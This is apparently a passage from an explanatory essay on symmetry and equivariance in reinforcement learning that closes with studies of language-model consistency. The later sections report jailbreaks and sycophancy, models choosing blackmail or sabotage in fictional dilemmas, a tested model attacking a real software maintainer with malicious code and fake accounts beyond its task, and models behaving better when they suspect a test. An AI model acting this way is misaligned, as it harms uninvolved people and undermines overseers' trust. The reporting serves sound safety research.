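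A robot's left and right sensors can also differ. If the right-hand distance sensor reads 10 per cent too high and the policy stops the robot at a reading of 50 centimetres, the robot will stop 50 centimetres from a wall on its left but about 45 centimetres from one on its right.

Fixed obstacles can break a symmetry when the state doesn't include them. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a 15×15 grid where the state contains only the positions of the agent and the goal. A quarter turn moves both positions but leaves the obstacles where they are, so a rotated route may run into one. In another version, the agent can cross half of the obstacles but loses 0.5 reward each time. Those cells break the symmetry only through the reward, because the agent moves through them as it would through open cells.

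Traffic rules distinguish left from right even though the physics of driving does not. A mirror-equivariant policy that correctly keeps left in Britain must also keep right if the car strays into the right-hand lane, because that scene is the mirror image. Apart from signs and lettering, the mirrored scene matches a French road, where keeping right would be correct. The mirror maps the British MDP to the French one, but it is not a symmetry of either.

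A symmetry can also appear broken because of a hidden variable. In *Beyond Topology*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk with a failed joint without telling it which joint had failed. The same sensor reading can require different actions, depending on which joint has failed.

Su and colleagues' definition of a symmetric task also requires a starting state and its mirror image to be equally likely. Training with the lava always on the left violates this condition, but the best action in the mirrored corridor is still the mirrored action, so one-sided training data are not evidence that the environment itself is asymmetric.

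### A weak floor on the goal side

Let W be the mirrored corridor M, with the lava on the right and the goal on the left, but with a weak floor on the goal side. If the agent steps left, it falls through, which ends the episode with reward −1 and cost 1. It can also stop safely, as in the vase example. The state records the positions of the lava and the goal but not the condition of the floor. Suppose the agent meets only T and W, and one training episode in ten takes place in W.

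| Move | Reward in T | Reward in W | Average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the lava | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Towards the goal | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

With an ordinary lookup table, the agent learns to go right in T and, after a few falls, to stop in W. Its average return is then 0.9, with no further harm. An agent with the mirror symmetry built in has a single entry for moving towards the goal in both corridors. This entry settles at 0.8, which is better than stopping, so the agent heads for the goal in both and falls every time in W.

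Further training does not help, because 0.8 is the best average return any equivariant policy can earn here. Raising the share of episodes in W does not help either, because once more than half are in W, the average return for "towards the goal" drops below 0 and the agent stops in both corridors, giving up the reward in T. Unlike in the vase example, the reward here reflects the danger, but the built-in symmetry prevents the agent from stopping in W alone.

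*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives a lower bound on the resulting error. If a model must give the same output for every transformed version of an input, its best output is the average of the true values, and its mean squared error is at least their variance. The true value of stepping towards the goal is +1 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the other, so the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the mean squared error can't fall below that even with a larger network or more data.

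Adding the floor to the state would restore the symmetry. The mirror image of W would then be a corridor with lava on the left and a weak floor on the right, which is not T, so an equivariant agent could go right in T and stop in W. A designer who suspects a hidden difference between two sides may do better to add a sensor than to give up the symmetry.

### How a local break spreads

The shared estimate can also lead the agent to choose badly before it reaches W, even at a state that breaks no symmetry itself. Suppose the agent is at an entrance where it can leave with a reward of 0.5 or walk into W. The best it can earn in W is 0, by stopping. But the shared estimate values W at 0.8, or 0.72 after applying a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent walks in.

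Chang and colleagues derive a general bound on this effect. They compare the true MDP with a symmetric one, which they construct by averaging rewards and transition probabilities over all transformed versions. For each state-action pair, let ε_R be the difference in reward between the two MDPs. Let ε_P be the total variation distance between the next-state distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The error from a single update is then at most

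δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ V ε_P(s, a)

where V is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. Later updates carry the error to other states, and the optimal action values of the two MDPs differ by at most

(largest δ) / (1 − γ)

In the corridor, averaging T and W with equal weight gives "towards the goal" a reward of 0, so ε_R is 1 in both. If both outcomes end the episode, ε_P is 0. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 10, while the largest actual difference is 1.

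The bound can be far looser when obstacles change the transitions. In the grid, γ is 0.99, so V is 100. If a wall blocks a step in only one of its four rotated versions, ε_P for that step is 0.75, δ is 148.5 and the bound is 14,850. With these rewards, though, no two action values can differ by more than 200. The bound correctly shows where the error comes from, but it is too loose to use as a safety margin.

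Chang and colleagues also show how the error spreads in the grid. They rotate the goal, leave the obstacles in place, and compare the optimal values with those before the rotation. The largest differences are near the obstacles, but they extend well into open areas. An equivariant DQN agent trained in such a grid makes some poor moves there.

### Using a symmetry only where it holds

To limit the damage, Chang and colleagues train an equivariant value network alongside an ordinary one, and use a gate to choose between them for each state and action:

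1. Two predictors, one equivariant and one ordinary, learn what each action leads to. Where the symmetry holds, both can be accurate. Where it fails, the equivariant predictor can only learn an average.
2. The program measures how much their predictions disagree, and labels unusually large disagreements as breaks in the symmetry. The usual threshold is the mean disagreement plus a chosen number of standard deviations.
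3. The gate, another network, learns to predict these labels.
4. If the gate reports a break, the agent uses the ordinary value network. Otherwise it uses the equivariant one.

With a perfect gate, the error bound is zero. For continuous actions, there is also a policy gate, which switches to the ordinary policy if any action in the current state looks suspect.

In the corridor, the equivariant predictor would learn that a step towards the goal succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The ordinary predictor would learn that it always succeeds in T and never in W. Their distributions are therefore 0.1 apart in T and 0.9 apart in W. With a threshold between these values, the agent stops using the symmetry for the dangerous step in W, but still shares its estimate across both corridors for the step "towards the lava", where the symmetry holds.

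In grids without obstacles, the gated DQN matched the strictly equivariant one. As the researchers added up to 40 obstacles, the strictly equivariant agent deteriorated fastest and the gated one earned the highest returns. The gated agent also did best when crossing some obstacles carried a penalty of 0.5, and when 35 per cent of moves went in a random wrong direction.

The results with SAC on simulated robots were more mixed. The gated method did best on a four-legged ant and on a robot arm (UR5e) that had to reach a given position and orientation. On the arm, the strictly equivariant version became unstable or failed to learn. Strict equivariance gave the highest final return on a swimming robot with nearly exact symmetry. Ordinary SAC finished slightly ahead on a one-legged hopper, although the gated version learned faster.

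These experiments measure return rather than harm. To protect a vase, the predictors would also have to predict harm. The gate learns from steps the agent has already taken, so the agent would probably have to fall through the weak floor before the gate could flag it. Chang and colleagues add that when something like gravity breaks the symmetry almost everywhere, the method mostly uses the ordinary networks and gains little.

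### Learning an imperfect symmetry

Sometimes the symmetry is real but the designer's description of it is slightly wrong. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) gives the example of throwing a ball of paper into a bin with either hand. The arms may differ in strength, but with practice a person learns different muscle commands that produce mirrored throws.

Adaptive Symmetry Learning starts with an approximate map from each action to its mirrored version and corrects this map during training. A penalty pulls the policy towards the corrected symmetry, except near states that are their own mirror images or where the pull would make the policy worse. In tests on a simulated four-legged ant, the method recovered from large disturbances to the symmetry and applied what it had learned to symmetric states hidden from the agent during training. It matched or beat the alternatives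 in most scenarios.

Suppose the right motor of a two-wheeled robot delivers only 80 per cent of the commanded force. Abreu and colleagues' method, Adaptive Symmetry Learning, could learn that a command of 1 on the left corresponds to 1.25 on the right, and continue to share experience between the sides. Chang and colleagues' gate does not change the map, so it would have to treat many movements as breaks. The gate is better suited to the weak floor, because no adjusted action reaches the goal in W. Adaptive Symmetry Learning also fits one relation to all states, which suits it poorly to a break in a single place.

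### One fixed fault or many mirrored faults

A robot's training can be symmetric even if it includes joint failures that make the robot asymmetric. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, 70 per cent of training episodes had no fault. In the others, the program picked one of the robot's 12 joints at random and cut its torque to zero. Each fault was as likely as its mirror image, so the MDP is symmetric if its state includes the fault. The symmetry would be broken if only the rear-right calf joint ever failed.

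The robot cannot observe the fault directly, but it receives the last 30 frames (about 0.6 seconds) of its readings and actions. A failure on the left and the same failure on the right produce mirrored histories, so an equivariant policy can respond to each on the correct side.

An equivariant policy can fail on a symmetric set of faults if it has no history to use. For example, a factory might ship two-wheeled robots, half with a weak left motor and half with a weak right motor. On a straight path, an equivariant policy whose only input is the current view of the road sends the same command to both wheels, so every robot veers off course even though the average drift is zero.

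Wei and colleagues' equivariant network reached an average return of 9.4 with a disabled hip joint, compared with 4.8 for ordinary PPO and 7.9 for PPO with mirrored copies. The network also encodes which joints are connected, so symmetry alone does not explain this gain. Another equivariant network without that information reached only 4.6, and only two of its five training runs passed the basic walking test.

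One network assumed too much symmetry by treating all four legs as interchangeable, although front and back legs have different roles. With a disabled hip, adding correctly mirrored copies of experience lowered its score from 5.9 to 2.6, so the correct data did not make up for the wrong constraint in the network. On the real robot with a disabled calf joint, however, the copies reduced this network's speed error from 0.83 to 0.54 metres per second. These speed errors come from the longer-lasting of two trials for each version.

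### From a simplified model to the full system

A simplified simulator used for training may also not be equivalent to the full system. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In the simplified model, the policy sets the drone's pitch (its forward or backward tilt) directly. On the full drone, a separate controller has to rotate it to the commanded pitch, which takes time. If the policy commands a backward tilt to brake near a wall, the drone may briefly keep accelerating towards the wall while it rotates.

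Suppose training limits the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified model to δ, so the probability of ever leaving the safe region during a run is also at most δ. Rabiei and colleagues prove that the probability of staying safe on the full system is at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- e₀ is the expected initial gap between the requested and actual pitch.
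- α is the fraction of that gap that remains after each step.
- β measures how much a change in the request adds to the gap.
- D limits the total expected change in the request over the run.
- L measures how strongly a gap in pitch affects the probabilities of the next position and velocity.

The proof adds up the differences in transition probabilities at each step, since the probability of a safe run cannot change by more than their total. Suppose δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0, β = 0.1 and D = 2. If the controller halves the gap at every step (α = 0.5), the guaranteed probability of safety is 93.5 per cent. If 90 per cent of the gap remains after each step (α = 0.9), it falls to 77.5 per cent. A designer can raise this guarantee by training with a smaller δ, improving the controller or limiting how quickly the policy changes its requests.

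In the experiment, the goal was on the boundary of the safe region, so even a slight overshoot counted as a violation. The researchers tested each controller setting from 100 starting points. Violations occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest gaps between requested and actual pitch. A setting with no violations in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

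The experiment supports the predicted trend but does not test the bound itself. The theorem assumes that a small gap in pitch causes only a small change in the next-state distribution. The simulated drone's equations contain no noise, so two slightly different pitches lead to two different next states with certainty. The total variation distance between these outcomes is the maximum possible, however close they are.

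### Evidence for and against a symmetry

An agent trained only in T may later face M, where the floor is sound, or W, which looks the same as M but has a weak floor.

| What the agent does | Result in M | Result in W |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | lava, cost 1 | lava, cost 1 |
| Goes towards the goal | goal, cost 0 | falls, cost 1 |
| Stops in any unfamiliar corridor | reward 0, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 0 |

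An agent that fails to transfer a true equivalence causes harm in M if it always goes right, but only loses reward if it stops. An agent that transfers a false equivalence causes harm in W. Let p be the probability that the floor is sound, and suppose the designer considers a fall ten times as bad as reaching the goal is good. Going towards the goal is then worthwhile only if p > 10(1 − p), so p must be above about 91 per cent. If the designer allows at most a 1 per cent risk of a fall, p must be at least 99 per cent.

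Building an imperfect symmetry into a network can still improve its average performance. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained an equivariant network to predict movements in a simulated world and gradually broke the world's rotational symmetry. The network's error in unseen orientations rose from 0.30 to 0.94, where 1 corresponds to predicting no change. The error stayed below that of an ordinary network trained without rotated copies, even when the symmetry was more than half broken. But a low average error can hide a large error in a particular situation, such as at a single weak floor.

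Designers can test a suspected symmetry on recorded data before using it. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2021) presents a method for tasks in which each action has a fixed outcome. If the task has finitely many states, the method transforms every recorded transition and counts how many of the results also appear in the data. If the share of matches exceeds a threshold, it adds all the transformed transitions to the training data.

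With data from T alone, none of the mirrored steps appear, so the test rejects the symmetry whether the other corridor is M or W. It treats missing evidence as contrary evidence, which is cautious but prevents transfer where the agent has the least experience. With plenty of data, the threshold can let dangerous exceptions through. If 990 of 1,000 mirrored transitions match and the other ten involve the weak floor, the symmetry passes a 95 per cent threshold, and the program adds false records of safe steps across that floor. The test also checks only transitions, not rewards or costs, so it could miss the vase.

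An agent can get evidence from recent experience during use, as the 30-frame history provided for the failed joint. It might also test the floor by placing a weight on it. Matching behaviour elsewhere is weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues trained a robot to turn in one direction only, and the real robot then turned stably in the other direction too. This is evidence that the robot's body is symmetric, but it provides no information about the floor.

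An agent should need more evidence to assume that something is safe than to assume that it is dangerous. If it wrongly assumes that a danger carries over to the mirrored side, it usually loses some reward, but if it wrongly assumes that a safe step does, it may be harmed. A cautious agent could therefore carry over "avoid the lava" immediately, but wait for evidence about the floor before it carries over "the way to the goal is safe". This only works if the agent can wait safely. The agent in the corridor can stop, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to.

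## Language models and reworded situations

For a language model, the state is the text it has received and written so far, and an action is the next token. A developer may train the model to refuse a harmful request in one wording and later find that it complies with the same request in another wording. These two texts correspond to the corridor and its mirror image, but no formula determines which texts are equivalent.

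Bisimulation still applies in principle, but the reward usually comes from a person or another network that grades the replies. If the wording of a prompt affects the grade, two prompts with the same meaning lead to different rewards, so they are not equivalent under bisimulation.

The right response to a transformed text also depends on the kind of change:

| Change | What the model should do | When the texts are not equivalent |
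|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Give the same answer | The new wording drops a condition |
| Different name | Give the same advice about the new person | The name carries relevant information |
| Options relabelled | Choose the same option under its new label | The labels mean something themselves |
| Translation | Give the same answer in the other language | The language suggests a country with other laws |
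| Task instead of question | Avoid acts it would call harmful | The task includes permission that the question leaves out |

Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites studies in which models' verdicts on moral dilemmas varied between samples, and superficial rewording made them even less stable. If a model approves of an act with probability 0.7 under each of two wordings, one answer to each wording will still disagree 42 per cent of the time by chance. A tester therefore has to compare the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement between repeated answers to the same wording.

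### Moral consistency as equivariance

*Alignment from equivariance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that moral and legal consistency can be treated as equivariance. Its example is a case of embezzlement. If someone changes the name of the person involved, the model's advice should refer to the new person and otherwise stay the same. In the notation used for policies,

π(f(s)) = g(π(s))

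where f changes the name in the description s and g changes it in the advice. If the advice is just "report this person to the police", it contains no name, so the requirement reduces to invariance.

The author hopes this would let models learn more from the same amount of human feedback. Equivariant image networks can learn from much less data, and the post cites a tenfold reduction. In a language model, one thumbs-down might then discourage a whole family of equivalent responses.

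The author calls the idea a research direction and admits that there is no obvious way to build a moral principle into a network. Unlike rotations, moral principles are not easy to define. The post suggests starting with a toy model that produces only two-word sentences. Commenters point to transformers with built-in geometric symmetries, but these also require someone to specify the transformations first.

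Canonicalisation would work if only names changed. A program could replace each name with a placeholder, pass the text to the model and restore the names in its answer. The model's verdict could not then depend on the names, whatever the model had learned. The same method does not extend to paraphrases, because there is no fixed rule that a program can use to replace and restore the wording.

Similarity of meaning also does not define an equivalence relation, because if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A must be equivalent to C. Suppose a designer treats two requests as equivalent whenever they differ by one word that barely changes the meaning. A long enough chain of such changes could link a harmless request to a harmful one, and exact invariance would then require the same response to both. Using a measure of distance between texts instead avoids this problem, but in the embedding-space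 bound of Gunter and colleagues, a small distance did not guarantee the same meaning.

People also disagree about which changes are morally irrelevant. *Alignment from equivariance* suggests that a name might sometimes matter. If someone assaults a man, apparently at random, there may be reason to ask different follow-up questions depending on whether the victim is called Ahmed or Colin, even though the same law should apply if the situations turn out to be identical. The post also gives an example from image recognition, where a network that ignores scale may be unable to tell a real truck from a toy one in a satellite photograph.

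*Moral gauge theory*, another forum post, goes further and looks for a reward with features that stay the same when the evaluator switches between moral frameworks. It also suggests that phrases with similar meanings should receive similar moral evaluations. The author concedes that nobody knows which symmetries are correct, because moral reasoning gets no measurable feedback to settle the matter. As a fallback, the author proposes discarding any reward function that lacks a suitable invariance, but someone still has to choose which invariance to test for.

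Moral frameworks often disagree about which situations are equivalent. A utilitarian may treat causing a death and allowing one as equivalent if the consequences are the same, while many deontologists would not. A designer who builds that equivalence into a model has adopted the first view, and further training cannot teach the model to separate the two cases.

### Moral rewards in matrix games

Games with a table of payoffs avoid some of this difficulty because their rules define the situation precisely. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

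The researchers based the rewards on explicit moral rules instead of human ratings. A deontological reward penalised the agent for defecting against a partner who had previously cooperated. A utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The researchers then tested the agents on four other matrix games.

They also renamed the actions. The learned policies carried over to new names, so the agents had learned more than to produce a particular token. But when the researchers kept the names from training and swapped their meanings, the agents' behaviour changed. This resembles the corridor with rewired buttons, except that the agent could see the change because the prompt gave the payoffs for each label. An equivariant policy would have followed the payoffs and switched labels. Training had apparently tied part of the policy to the old tokens.

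The utilitarian agent always cooperated, even in games where cooperating did not maximise the players' total score. The training game may explain why. Suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 4 and the other player scores 0. The totals are then 6, 2 and 4, so "always cooperate" and "maximise the total" lead to the same action throughout training. The two rules differ only in a game where some other outcome has the highest total, just as "always go right" and "go away from lava" differ only in the mirrored corridor.

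*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the long training and the similarity between training and test games make it hard to prove that these agents generalised. It instead trains models on both moral reasoning and decisions, then tests them on unseen scenarios. Researchers can also keep a game's payoffs and change the story around them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which studies social dilemmas with moral framings, cites Lorè and Heydari's finding that the framing can influence a model's strategic choices.

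### Training on pairs of prompts

A model may answer a plain question correctly but agree with the user when the user states a wrong opinion (sycophancy). It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request is surrounded by extra text, such as a role-play scenario (a jailbreak). In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat both as failures of invariance, meaning that the model's behaviour changes when it should stay the same.

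Their main method, which James Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works as follows:

1. Record the model's own response to a clean prompt.
2. Add irrelevant text to the prompt, such as a user's opinion or a role-play frame.
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

This is data augmentation for language models, with the model's own good behaviour as the target. A second method works on activations. For an altered prompt p′ and its clean version p, it adds the penalty

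average of ‖h(p′) − h₀(p)‖²

where h is the model's current activations and h₀ its activations before training. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Because h₀ stays fixed, the penalty pulls the altered prompt towards the original clean one and never the other way round.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each figure is an average over two sets of test prompts.

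| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Same response | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Same activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one jailbreak test, training on responses cut the jailbreak success rate from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. The tests mixed jailbreak types seen in training with new types, so these figures do not show how well the protection carried over to the new types.

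The harmless requests in the second column were chosen to look harmful, and training on responses made the model refuse substantially more of them. Some of the refusal therefore transferred to situations that only resembled dangerous ones. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would help. They warn that a model may learn to ignore too much of a prompt, or become consistently unsafe if its response to the clean prompt was unsafe. They avoided the second problem by keeping only examples where the model had refused the clean request.

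The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. In the small model Gemma 3 4B, however, training on responses made the model less sycophantic but moved its activations for clean and altered prompts further apart. Two prompts therefore do not need similar activations to get the same response.

Measuring sycophancy also requires a baseline, because a model may choose the suggested answer for other reasons. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which compares four consistency methods, subtracts the rate at which a model gives that answer without the suggestion from the rate with it. If a model gives the answer 40 per cent of the time with the suggestion and 10 per cent without, the score is 30 percentage points.

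### Training on the test or on reasons

Someone has to supply the altered prompts for consistency training, and a developer cannot list every situation in which a model might act badly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training data that closely resembled a test with data that did not. The test put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

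| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the dilemmas with reasoning | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas helped surprisingly little. Adding reasons to the responses helped much more, although the AI avoided the unethical act with or without them. Three million tokens of advice data worked as well as about 85 million tokens from the larger set of dilemmas, even though the AI in the advice data faced no dilemma and used no tools.

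Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best in the audits' overall misbehaviour category. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

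Training on examples of advice was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The quality of the reasoning therefore mattered a great deal. However, the advice data also covered situations different from those in the test, so the reasoning may not account for all of the wider transfer.

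Kutasov and colleagues also found a failure much like the changed-name case in *Alignment from equivariance*. In a story about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suggest that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that under another name the model relied on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models described their values differently depending on whether they were asked what "you" think or what "Claude" thinks.

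Small additions to the training setting also helped. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, while the AI in the test used tools on its own. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations and varied the instructions, misbehaviour on the test fell faster, even though the model never needed the tools. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels had a similar effect.

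Earlier training can also affect how a model generalises. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them on examples of behaviour. As in the corridor, the examples fitted more than one rule, and two models fine-tuned on the same examples could end up with different values depending on the documents used earlier.

### From answering questions to acting

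The advice data improved how models acted in fictional dilemmas, but models that give good answers do not always act well. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

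In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case without internet access. On long tasks, models often continue from a summary of their earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

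With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic itself replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared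 with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

Comparing a model's answers with its actions resembles a metamorphic test, in which a model that classifies an act as harmful and out of scope should not carry it out. Answering and acting are not related by a symmetry, because only an attack changes the outside world. The question also directs the model's attention to harm, whereas the task does not. Depending on the model, 43 to 89 per cent of runs with an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In those runs, the model may never have applied the judgement it gave when asked.

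In other runs, Mythos 5 considered the maintainer but concluded on poor grounds that the person was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although human programmers use such files too. A simulated project and a real one can look alike, as the corridors with sound and weak floors did. But here the summary contained the information needed to tell them apart, and the model still attacked.

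Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, and doing so would require details of how Anthropic trained the model. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had used its newer training methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. If Mythos 5 is one of those models, the methods' success on fictional dilemmas did not carry over to this task.

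Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment, which generally leads models not to attack. If so, its good behaviour might not fully carry over to a real task that it does not mistake for a test.
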